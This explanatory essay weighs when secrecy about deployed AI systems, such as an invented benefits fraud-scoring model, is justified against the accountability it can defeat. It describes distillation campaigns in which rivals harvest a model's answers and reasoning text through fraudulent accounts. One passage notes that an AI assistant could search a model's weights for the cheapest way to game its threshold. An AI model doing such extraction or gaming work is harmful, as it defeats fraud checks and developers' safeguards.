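# When secrecy about deployed AI systems is justified and when it defeats accountability

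## What can be kept secret about an AI system, and from whom

Public bodies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or a visit from an inspector. Many keep parts of these systems secret, such as the code, the data behind it, the score at which the system flags someone, or the test results. They usually argue that disclosure would give competitors something valuable or help people cheat or attack the system. Some critics want the material published, while others would accept a court, regulator or auditor inspecting it in confidence. The dispute is older than AI, and much of the law that governs it developed around trade secrets, freedom of information and ordinary lawsuits.

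In an invented case, a benefits agency buys a model that scores claims for fraud risk. The software company that built the model is its developer and, because it also sells the model, its vendor. The agency is the deployer, because it uses the scores to make or support decisions. The model scores every new claim from 0 to 100. A claim that scores 70 or more goes to an investigator, who withholds payment until the check is over. The package also includes a language model that writes the investigator a one-page summary of the file.

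The agency and the vendor could hide the system's existence, or admit that it exists and hide its purpose. They could withhold the inputs (the facts about each claimant that go into the score, such as rent or changes of address) and the training data (the past cases from which the model learned). They could also withhold the source code (the program's human-readable instructions), the model weights (the numbers that the model learned in training and that largely determine what it does), and the threshold of 70. Finally, they could keep secret the system prompt (the standing instructions for the language model that writes the summaries), the test results, and the incident records (the log of what went wrong after launch).

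The table shows what the agency might choose to give the public, a claimant whose payment it has stopped, a court, a regulator, and an auditor it hires to check the system. "In part" means a summary or a redacted copy. "In confidence" means the reader may inspect the material but may not publish it.

| Item | Public | Claimant | Court | Regulator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Open | No | Open | Open | Open |
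| Purpose | Open | No | Open | Open | Open |
| Inputs | In part | In part | In confidence | In confidence | In confidence |
| Training data | No | No | In confidence | In part | In part |
| Source code | No | No | In confidence | No | No |
| Model weights | No | No | No | No | No |
| Threshold | No | No | In confidence | In confidence | In confidence |
| System prompt | No | No | In confidence | No | In confidence |
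| Test results | In part | No | In confidence | In confidence | In confidence |
| Incident records | No | No | In confidence | In confidence | No |

That makes fifty choices, and some of the combinations are odd. The agency has published a contract notice, so the public can find out about the system, but its letter to the claimant mentions only a "review". The auditor never sees the incident records, so the vendor could truthfully advertise an independent audit by someone who knew nothing of the failures. The court gets the source code without the weights, but the code of a learned model shows how it computes and very little about whom it flags. Calling such a system "secret" or "open" describes only a few of these choices.

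### Who has to be able to judge

The cells matter because some of these audiences need what they see to hold others accountable. People use the word "accountability" loosely. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, compared the popular notion to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Some scholars would require only reporting and debate, but Bovens includes consequences because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever imposes, distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. The forum need not impose the sanction itself. An ombudsman, for example,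 typically exposes a fault and leaves parliament to press the minister.

Under this definition, transparency helps accountability but is not the same thing. The agency could post its test results on a website and never answer a question about them. It could also show everything to a judge behind closed doors and lose its case, thereby answering for its conduct without the public reading anything. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later academic account that divides the relationship into much the same steps, quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who puts establishing the facts first. Bovens likewise asks whether a forum has "enough inquisitive powers" to bring abuses to light. As a working test, then, secrecy defeats accountability when the body that must judge cannot get what it needs to do so.

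What a body needs to see depends on the question it has to answer. If the claimant appeals, the tribunal has to decide whether the suspicion was justified in that one case. It needs the facts that went into the score, a way to check them, and an idea of how much each one counted, but it probably doesn't need the model's weights. A regulator investigating whether the model flags disabled claimants more often than others needs results for thousands of people and has little use for any one file. Withholding those results might not harm the appeal but could make the investigation fail.

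Who counts as the forum is debatable. In Bovens's account, officials answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and parliament in some sense to the voters. Voters must judge whether the agency should be scoring claimants at all, and an auditor's confidential inspection gives them very little to go on. Bovens also values accountability as a way for officials to learn. Public findings show others in similar positions what works and what does not, and much of that benefit is lost when the findings stay confidential.

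A purchased system adds what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to a decision. The agency can say that it relied on the score, and the vendor can say that it only supplied software. Bovens wrote about public authorities, which have duties to explain themselves to somebody. The vendor owes its duties mostly to the agency, under their contract. The agency may therefore have to answer to the claimant without knowing how the score was produced, while the vendor knows but has no duty to explain it.

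### Secrets that nobody knows to ask about

All of this assumes that someone has asked a question, and the claimant in the example has no reason to ask one. David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) applies to governments a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. A secret is shallow when outsiders know that someone is keeping something from them but not what it is, and deep when they do not know that there is anything to know. In Scheppele's illustration, an employee who hears that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance can decide whether to try to find out what happened there, but she cannot make that decision if she never hears of the meeting. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) notes that people who file freedom of information requests face the same obstacle, because it is hard to request a document they do not suspect exists.

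Pozen's own contribution was to treat depth as a matter of degree, measured by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they find out. Forty fraud investigators who know about a scoring model probably share an outlook and a habit of discretion, so telling one government lawyer whose job is to check legality may make more difference than telling another forty investigators. Timing matters because people can influence a plan only before officials carry it out. Pozen would still count a plot as a deep secret if the public learned of it the moment it succeeded. By the same reasoning, an agency that reveals its model after years of use has disclosed it too late for anyone to object to the purchase.

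How much people know is the difficult measure to apply, because the answer depends on how one describes the secret. Everybody knows that benefits agencies look for fraud, so the model might count as a shallow secret, one more method of doing what everybody expects. Pozen admits that he has no categorical answer for such cases, but he asks whether what the public already knew gave it meaningful notice of what was withheld. His example is the radiation experiments that the US government ran on human subjects during the Second World War. Americans knew that their government was keeping military secrets but did not suspect this one. A line on the claim form such as "we carry out checks" would arguably also fail to give meaningful notice, since few readers would take it to mean that software ranks every applicant by suspicion.

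Deep secrecy is useful to an agency that hunts fraud, because people can't try to beat a model they haven't heard of. Pozen grants that deep secrets can serve their keepers and that some are harmless. He still finds them much harder to justify than shallow ones, because outsiders who don't know a secret exists can't check or influence what its keepers do. His remedy is for officials to publish the rules under which they keep secrets without revealing the secrets themselves, an idea close to the one behind public registers of AI systems. Deep secrecy is the worst case for the working test, because the court or the regulator won't ask for information about a system if nobody brings it a question.

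### How the law treats a demand to see

Once someone does ask, the vendor will most likely reply that the material is a trade secret. Under US federal law, as the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined* explains, the information must actually be secret, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it so, and it must have economic value because it is secret. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) covers a broad range of material, including formulas, programs and codes, so the vendor's source code fits easily. The threshold fits less well, because if the agency chose 70 based on how many investigators it has, a rival software company could do little with the number. No office examines or registers trade secrets, so an owner's claim stands until somebody contests it. The law protects the owner against people who obtain the information by improper means such as theft,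 bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy, but not against competitors who reverse-engineer the product or arrive at the same idea independently. Nothing in the definition entitles the owner to withhold the information from a court or a regulator.

A freedom of information request goes to the agency, because the right covers information that public authorities hold. Under Britain's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2000), anyone may ask an authority for information and has separate rights to be told in writing whether the authority holds it and to receive it. The authority has 20 working days to respond, according to the University of Kent's *About the act*. It may refuse only on grounds in the Act, most of which are exemptions. Section 43, in *Part II Exempt information*, covers trade secrets and anything whose release would, or would be likely to, harm someone's commercial interests. A fraud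 team would also cite the exemption for preventing crime. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, advises authorities that every part of section 43 is subject to the public interest test, which weighs the good that disclosure would do against the harm. Other exemptions are absolute, and the authority does not have to release information they cover, as the ICO's *The prejudice test* explains. Section 43 also lets an authority neither confirm nor deny that it holds the information if doing either would cause commercial harm. Such a reply can keep a system's existence officially secret, although the requester already suspects that it exists. A requester who is still dissatisfied can complain to the Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. The tribunal may hold part of the hearing in a closed session, which the requester cannot attend and may learn about only through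 a summary, called a gist.

A claimant who sues in an American federal court has a stronger tool in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can make the other produce evidence. Rule 26 of the federal civil rules, which the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* reproduces, lets each side seek any unprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. Proportionality depends partly on how much access each side already has to the information, which helps a claimant against an agency that holds all of it. Information is not exempt merely because it has commercial value. However, a party initially has to volunteer only the documents that it may use to support its own side, so the incident records will come out only if the claimant's lawyer thinks to ask for them. Even that initial duty does not apply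 when a judge reviews an agency's decision on the existing administrative record, a common way to challenge a refusal of federal benefits.

If the vendor objects, the judge can issue a protective order, which lets named people see secret material if they do not pass it on. Rule 26 allows the judge, for good cause, to forbid disclosure altogether or to control how a trade secret is disclosed. The Northern District of California, the federal court district that includes Silicon Valley, offers a template, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*, with up to three levels of protection. At the middle level, "attorneys' eyes only", the claimant's outside lawyers and approved experts may read a document that the claimant may not. At the highest, they read source code on a secured computer in a room without internet access, and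 the other side may watch to make sure they copy nothing. Either party can contest a label. If the two sides cannot agree, the company that applied the label has to file a motion and persuade the judge to keep it. The motion is due at most 21 days after the challenge, and the label lapses if the company misses the deadline. The template also restricts the use of protected material to the one lawsuit, so an expert who finds a fault in the scoring code cannot warn other claimants about it unless the fault becomes public at trial or the company or the court lifts the restriction.

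## The case for secrecy on commercial grounds

The vendor of the benefits model paid to build it and can earn the money back only if other firms cannot take it. The European Union's legislators accepted this argument in the preamble to their trade secret law, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016). They reasoned that businesses invest in know-how because they expect a return, and that some can earn it only by keeping the know-how secret. When someone steals the secret, the owner loses its "first-mover returns", and investment falls.

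Protection varied markedly between member states before the EU Trade Secrets Directive (Dubey, 2026, *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*). The Directive introduced the first common definition of a trade secret, which sets much the same three tests as American law. The information must be secret, it must have value because it is secret, and its holder must take reasonable steps to protect it. Information counts as secret if people who normally deal with it do not generally know it and cannot easily get it. A combination can qualify even when every component is common knowledge. This helps AI developers, who may be able to protect the mix of data and training settings that made a model work even if its basic design is in textbooks.

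The US Defend Trade Secrets Act changed one phrase in the federal definition of a trade secret. Under the older wording, which OpenJurist's *18 USC 1839* reproduces, the information had to derive its value from being unknown to "the public". The current test, in the Ninth Circuit's instruction, refers instead to "another person who can obtain economic value" from the information. A training technique that the public doesn't know therefore no longer qualifies if every AI laboratory knows it.

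Trade secrecy suits a model better than patents or copyright do. A trade secret needs no application and lasts as long as it is kept secret. A patent lasts about 20 years and binds even people who make the same invention independently, but its owner must publish how the invention works. Examination often takes longer than a model stays on sale, and patent offices refuse bare mathematical methods. Copyright arises automatically and requires no publication, but it protects the code as written, not the underlying method, so a competitor who read the code could write its own version. Lawyers still dispute whether copyright covers model weights, because an automatic procedure sets the numbers.

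Trade secret protection is also fragile, which explains why vendors resist disclosures that look minor. A company whose patent is infringed can win damages and still own the patent. But once a trade secret is public, its holder cannot return to its earlier position, according to the preamble to the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive.

### What it costs to build and to copy

Developers seldom publish their costs, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) includes figures from two of them. The Index is a recurring survey of what companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. IBM estimated that its small language model Granite 3 8B cost $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for finding good training settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million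 for later training and experiments. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, estimated that its own model cost $7 million to $8 million.

If the benefits vendor had IBM's costs, a rival that obtained the weights would have the finished model for almost nothing. A rival that obtained only the processed data and the settings would save the first $6 million and spend at most $4 million on the rest. Either could charge less than the vendor because it would have spent less. The vendor would have to match those prices and might never recover its $10 million. Investors who expected this would not fund the model, and the agency would have nothing to buy. On this reasoning, a law that forced publication would do the same damage as theft, and to every vendor at once.

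The commercial argument for secrecy is strong for weights and training recipes, but much weaker for a fraud model's threshold or error rates, because disclosing them would save a rival almost nothing. Not every business depends on hiding its weights. IBM, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all published the weights of the flagship models that Wan and colleagues examined, and a company can still earn money from a free model by selling services around it. But companies that give away the finished model tend to keep back how they made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. That is some evidence that developers see value in the recipe, although lawsuits over copyrighted training data give them another reason to hide it.

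### Distillation and the hidden reasoning

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its code or weights, through a process called distillation. The rival sends the model many prompts, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges that the technique is legitimate and that laboratories routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. But it objects that competitors use distillation to acquire another company's capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them.

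Many current models write out their working, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is especially useful to a distiller because the smaller model can learn the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Anthropic therefore normally shows users a summary of the reasoning instead of the original, according to Сизов's (2026) report for a Ukrainian news site, *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*.

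The accusations grew during 2026. In February Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Сизов reported, the company had counted nearly 200 million exchanges across five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them, all between May and July, to Alibaba. That month three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models since at least late 2024. Their joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), listed the extraction of reasoning text among the tactics and concluded that distillation had significantly shortened development and cut its cost. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot,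 according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

The accusations of distillation come from the companies that lose business and a government competing with China. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) interviews Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the charge against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and described distillation as a common industry technique. The published figures also do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The claim that rivals are collecting outputs on a huge scale is better supported than any estimate of how much they gain.

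Even at its strongest, the argument applies only to bulk access. A distiller wants millions of exchanges, while a tribunal reviewing one stopped payment needs the reasoning behind one summary, from which a rival could learn very little. Publishing every summary with its reasoning text would be riskier. Martindale (2026) observed in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that companies may find direct attacks fairly easy to stop but have more trouble with rivals who buy conversations from third parties. A public archive would give those rivals such material for free. The risk of distillation does not justify hiding the threshold, the test results or the incident records, because a distiller does not need them.

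### Tests in place of code

Vendors of forensic software also argue that their programs can be judged by testing, without the source code. Cybergenetics sells TrueAllele, which estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. The company's founder, Mark Perlin, has long maintained that validation studies show whether the program works and that its source code would add nothing useful. In such a study, a laboratory mixes DNA from known donors, runs the program, and counts how often it implicates someone whose DNA is absent. This gives an error rate for the whole program, however it was written, which an expert could not work out by reading the code. On this argument, disclosing the code would expose the vendor to copying without helping the defendant assess the program's reliability.

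This is a good argument about what most people need to know, but tests show only how a program performs under the conditions tested. A program that does well on mixtures from two people may do badly on mixtures from five, and a coding error that matters only in rare cases can go unnoticed in hundreds of trials. Judges have disagreed about whether a defendant needs the code as well. A vendor who makes this argument must also be open about the tests, since a court cannot rely on a validation study whose methods and results it has not seen.

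### What developers withhold now

On that point, many developers of general-purpose models fall short. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 items, giving a point for each item a company disclosed adequately. They invited 23 companies to submit reports. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports on another six from public documents, using an AI agent to help search. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

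Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The fall from 2024 probably overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 items, left only nine unchanged and made several stricter. They also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14 points each. Still, some of the decline in transparency is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs published how much computing power it used for training, but it withheld the equivalent figure in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30%, so a low score partly reflects unwillingness to submit one.

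Companies disclosed least about their training data. They earned an average of 15% of the available points for its basic properties, such as size and languages, compared with 25% for data on how people use the models and 26% for computing power. Only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed, and only IBM and Writer published the cost of building their models.

The gaps in testing matter for the forensic vendors' argument. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the tests. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and a model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

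Wan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the silence. Companies may see their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage, which fits the investment argument. They may also hide training data because copyright owners are suing developers, and hide risk results because injured customers might sue. The last two motives are harder to defend, because the secrecy keeps evidence from potential plaintiffs and so from the courts.

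IBM scored 95 and earned every available point for disclosing how it built its model, so a company can publish this information. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which ask for assurances about what they buy, and its Granite models are modest in size. A leading laboratory could fairly argue that it has more to lose by publishing. xAI has made a version of that argument in *xAI v. Bonta*, its challenge to a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

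### Rivals, courts and claimants

The commercial case for secrecy is weaker when a vendor uses it against someone who is not a competitor. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive lets an owner act against people who copy its files without permission or break a duty of confidence. It does not override rules that require the owner to disclose a secret to the public, a court or an administrative authority in the public interest, and it treats legally required disclosure as lawful. An owner also has no claim against someone who revealed wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. An employee who exposed unlawful discrimination in the benefits model could rely on that exception.

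Vendors can answer that the Directive creates no right to see anything. It leaves access to other laws, and the authorities that receive a secret remain bound by their duties of confidentiality. A claimant might also pass the material to a rival, and nobody could undo the leak. These are fair reasons to restrict what a recipient does with the material, as Rule 26 already lets American judges do, but they don't justify refusing a court or a regulator altogether.

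A vendor can also claim more as a trade secret than the law protects. The Directive excludes trivial information and anything generally known in the trade. But a claim over "the system" might include its purpose, which the agency has published in a contract notice, or its use of the rent figure, which every competing fraud model may use too.

Embarrassing facts are harder to classify. Suppose the vendor's tests show that the model wrongly flags disabled claimants twice as often as others. Under the Directive's preamble, information has commercial value if, for example, its unlawful disclosure would undermine the holder's "business or financial interests". Disclosing this result might well do so, because the agency could cancel the contract. Under the American wording, the vendor would have to identify someone else who could profit from the information. Its lawyers might argue that a rival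 could quote the result in a sales pitch or learn which design to avoid, and a court might accept that. But the investment argument is about recovering the cost of a working product, so it doesn't justify hiding the product's failures from customers.

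## The case for secrecy on security grounds

An owner with nothing to fear from competitors may still worry that outsiders will use what they learn to cheat the system or break into it. Swire (2006) argued in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* that the incentive to disclose depends on two largely independent assessments, one of the effect on security and one of the effect on competition. A vendor that cannot show that publishing a threshold would help a rival may still argue that it would help people cheat the system, but it needs separate evidence for that claim.

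A refusal that cites "security" could refer to any of three dangers. The people the system assesses may game it by changing their data or behaviour to get a better result without becoming more deserving of it. An intruder may attack the system to read the files or alter the scores. Or somebody may steal or misuse a model that is dangerous in itself, or a dangerous discovery that researchers made with one. The table gives a rough estimate of how much each item would help such people.

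| Item | Gaming | Attack on the computer system | Misuse or theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and purpose | Some | Little | Little |
| Inputs | Some, if people can change them | Little | Little |
| Training data | Little | Some | Some, if the data are hazardous |
| Source code | Some, if it contains the scoring rules | Some | Some |
| Model weights | Much | Some | Much, if the model is powerful |
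| Threshold | Much | None | None |
| System prompt | Some | Some | Little |
| Test results | Little | Much, if they describe unfixed faults | Much, if they explain a dangerous method |
| Incident records | Some | Much, if they describe unfixed faults | Little |

Knowing a benefits model's threshold could help claimants game the model but would not help hackers, so an agency that withholds it to keep hackers out has given the wrong reason. The model's weights would also help claimants game it, because they show how much each input counts, but a thief could do little harm with a stolen copy. Theft of a leading general-purpose model's weights could do more harm, because whoever holds them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

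### Gaming a published line

*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) documents that public bodies and companies both defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a system they understood. The US tax authority uses a secret scoring formula to pick returns to audit and does not tell taxpayers their scores. Credit bureaus and insurers give similar reasons for hiding their methods. Automation makes the worry more serious. An interviewer who notices that every applicant has started wearing a suit can stop giving credit for suits, but a model returns the same score for the same data until someone changes it, so a trick that works once works on every decision the model makes.

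If the benefits model's threshold is 50 instead of 70, a score of 50 or more triggers a check. Claimants can lower their scores at a cost of £20 a point, and avoiding the check is worth £200 to them. If the agency publishes the threshold, a claimant who scores 54 can get just below it for about £80, a net gain of about £120. The gain shrinks as the score rises and disappears at 60. Every claimant who scores from 50 to just under 60 can therefore profit by moving below the threshold, and if they all do, the investigators will check none of them.

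Claimants who know that a model exists but not where its threshold is have to guess whether a change will work. A claimant who thinks a change has an even chance of working will value it at £100 and pay for no more than five points. On these figures, secrecy protects the agency's checks without harming claimants, provided that the model flagged them correctly.

### When the sums come out differently

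The calculation assumes that claimants can spend money to lower their scores. They can't if the points come from their age or last year's payment record, so the agency can publish the threshold without helping anyone get below it. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of an employer who prefers tall applicants for a job stocking high shelves. An applicant who learns of the preference can't become taller, but can point out that someone also has to stock the low shelves. Claimants could change other inputs, but doing so would be too expensive. For example, few people would move house to avoid a £200 nuisance.

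The calculation also assumes that the change is a sham. Suppose the model adds points when a claimant has not reported a change of address. Claimants who learn this and report the move lower their scores, and the agency gets the correct address it wanted. Cofone and Strandburg make the same point about borrowers who pay their bills on time because they have heard that it raises their credit score. These borrowers may have a selfish motive, but they have become better credit risks.

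Costs can also differ between honest and dishonest claimants. If the points come from missing documents, an honest claimant might get copies for £2 a point, while a dishonest one has to pay £40 a point for forgeries. A £200 benefit would then cover 100 points of honest paperwork but only five points of forgery. Publishing the line would improve the model, because honest claimants would drop out of the queue and most dishonest ones would stay in it. The gaming argument is strongest where cheating costs no more than complying, which usually means the input is only loosely related to what the agency wants to know.

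Cofone and Strandburg go further and defend some people who do fool the system, such as job applicants who change their names to avoid a bias that the model learned from past hiring. They argue that these applicants correct an error, though they admit that this view may be controversial. An agency could fairly reply that it can't let each claimant decide when the model is wrong.

What the agency publishes matters as much as whether it publishes. Cofone and Strandburg divide a scoring model into layers of proxies. In the benefits case, a database entry stands in for the claimant's real rent. The model uses that entry and other inputs to predict, perhaps, whether an investigator would find an overpayment. The overpayment stands in for fraud, which is what the agency cares about.

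Publishing the agency's decision to predict overpayments gives claimants no way to cheat, since they can do nothing about that decision. It also lets the public object that many overpayments are honest mistakes or the agency's own errors. The sources of the data are usually safe to publish too, since most claimants cannot alter a database that someone else keeps, and a claimant who sees the wrong rent on file can have it corrected. Cofone and Strandburg would often publish the list of inputs as well, but not their weights, as banks already do with credit decisions.

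They also argue that complexity protects a learned model, because a cheat would have to understand how dozens of inputs combine and then change several at once. That argument was more convincing in 2019. Today, anyone with the complete model could ask an AI assistant to search for the easiest combination of changes. Complexity still protects a model when only the list of inputs is public, but much less once the weights are public too.

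Agencies also have reasons to exaggerate the threat of gaming. A model that relies on loose proxies is the easiest to game and the most embarrassing to explain, so secrecy that prevents gaming also hides poor design. The agency could instead look for inputs that are harder to fake. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that anyone who hears a warning about gaming should ask which input a claimant could change, how hard that would be, and whether the change would be a sham. They do not conclude that such warnings are insincere.

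### The price of a secret rule

People who don't know a rule will try to guess it, and their guesses can make the system less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, gave this effect a name and a formula. Call the decision-maker's rule f and the public's guess at it f̂. Each person makes whatever changes seem worthwhile under the rule they believe in, and the decision-maker then applies the real one. The error err(f, f̂) is the probability that the result is wrong for a person picked at random. If the rule is public, people respond to the rule itself, and the error is err(f, f). The price of opacity is the difference:

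price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

A positive price means that secrecy has made the decisions worse.

In the benefits example, the price of opacity can be positive or negative. Suppose the agency should check exactly those claimants who would score 50 or more without gaming. Expecting some gaming, it sets the line at 40 and publishes it. Claimants between 40 and 50 pay up to £200 to get under the line. Those above 50 would have to pay more than £200, so they don't, and the agency checks the right people. If the agency instead keeps the line secret and everyone guesses 50, claimants between 40 and 50 think they are safe and do nothing, so the agency checks them all by mistake. If they make up 12% of claimants, the error rate rises from zero to 12%, and the price of opacity is 12 percentage points.

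Now suppose that the agency makes no allowance for gaming and sets the line at 50. If it publishes the line, everyone between 50 and 60 escapes. If it keeps the line secret and nobody tries to guess it, the agency makes no errors. With 8% of claimants in that band, secrecy lowers the error rate by 8 percentage points.

Ghalme and colleagues proved that secrecy makes decisions less accurate whenever the share of people whose result it changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate. Secrecy can correct a mistake only where the published rule would have made one, and every other change it makes is a new error. If secrecy changes the result for 12% of people and the published rule errs on 5%, secrecy corrects at most 5% and introduces new errors for at least 7%, so the error rate rises by at least two percentage points.

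They tested the idea on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American website where individuals lend to one another. They simulated how applicants would adjust details such as available credit after seeing how the lender had treated others. When each applicant had only a few examples to learn from, the price of opacity was about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples it was still about 4. Secrecy also hurt qualified applicants who would have won approval had they known the rule. When applicants had few examples, the lender wrongly turned down about half of this group. Applicants with few social contacts did worst, because they had fewer cases to learn from.

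These results are evidence about a mechanism, not about what borrowers do. The applicants' reactions were simulated, and the "right" answer for each was the website's own risk score, not whether the person repaid. The price of opacity also compares the same rule kept secret and published, not the best secret rule with the best published one. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that a secretive lender can sometimes beat the best open rule. In the benefits example, a secret line of 50 that nobody tries to guess is as accurate as a published line of 40, and claimants between 40 and 50 don't have to change anything to get under it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits Ghalme and colleagues with the first proof that releasing a rule can reduce error in this setting, not that it usually will.

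The effects of secrecy therefore depend a good deal on how much people can learn. In Germany, campaigners collected records from the public to reconstruct the secret formula behind the SCHUFA credit score. Borrowers know they have a credit score and have good reason to guess how it works. Claimants who have never heard of a fraud model won't change their behavior because of it, so keeping that model secret probably has smaller drawbacks. But the agency then depends on deep secrecy, in which claimants don't know the model exists, and the protection fades once letters about "reviews" start to circulate among claimants and their advisers.

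### Pits, cameras and keys

Computer security specialists often dismiss secrecy with the slogan "no security through obscurity". The idea behind it is Kerckhoffs's principle, named after a nineteenth-century cryptographer, which holds that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works and rely only on the secrecy of a key, such as a long random number. *Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than methods. People can use different keys in different places and replace a lost one, so a leak does limited damage. They can also calculate how long it would take to guess a random key, which they can't do for a method.

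By this standard, an agency should keep its passwords and access keys secret and design everything else to be safe to publish. If publishing the source code would let a stranger into the claims database, the agency has a flaw to fix, and an employee or former contractor may already know about it. Spain's government made a similar security argument about BOSCO, a program that decides who gets an electricity discount, and lost in the Supreme Court.

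*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) explains why secrecy can help soldiers but is less useful for most computer defences. Swire compares a pit covered with leaves to a hidden camera. The pit catches the first trespasser, but the others hear the crash and walk around it. The camera can film the same trespasser every night without being noticed. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers get only one attempt, learn little from it, or can't tell one another what they learned. Most computer defences face the opposite conditions, because an attacker can probe a firewall thousands of times with little effort and share the results online. Swire recommends openness about the design of firewalls, common software and encryption, but not necessarily about surveillance.

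A fraud model reveals little to the people it screens. Claimants it ignores learn nothing, and those it flags learn only that someone is checking them. Testing it is also slow, since people don't claim a benefit thousands of times a day. This supports a benefits agency's wish to hide the threshold for flagging a claim, but not its wish to hide the code that protects its database. A group that files many claims can learn faster, so the agency cannot count on the threshold staying secret.

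Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, uses a grid to compare how much a disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

Disclosure helps defenders most when many separate organisations use the same product and nobody can give them all orders. A software company has to tell millions of customers about a flaw to get them to install the repair, and some attackers will hear too, whereas an army can pass the warning down the chain of command. An agency that is the only user of a benefits model can repair a fault without telling anyone. But if forty agencies bought the model from the same vendor, each agency's incident records belong in the "information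 sharing" box, because the other thirty-nine need to know.

It is difficult to decide where a disclosure belongs among Swire's categories. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), an admiring early review, noted that Swire ranks the factors as high or low without assigning numbers. An agency and a journalist could easily rate the same test report differently. Swire warned that government agencies have strong incentives to hide too much, because they face no competition that would punish them for weak security. Swire also allowed for disclosing surveillance methods for reasons other than security, such as checking that officials obey the law.

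Secrecy can still be useful as an extra layer. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, argues that it makes an attacker work harder, although a defence that depends mainly on an undiscovered flaw is brittle. An agency that has just found a fault relies on such a defence until it finishes the repair. Swire's interviews with security experts suggested that word of a new attack often spreads surprisingly slowly, which gives the owner time to fix the problem before announcing it. This supports withholding an incident record until the repair is done, but not permanently. It doesn't apply to a record of the model wrongly flagging people, since an intruder learns nothing from it.

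### Dangerous findings

Some flaws take years to fix because nobody can repair them one program at a time. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics and have always existed, so users have to replace the affected methods with post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods that rests on different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said that the US government's post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat.

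Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on "what to disclose and when", and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had expected to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

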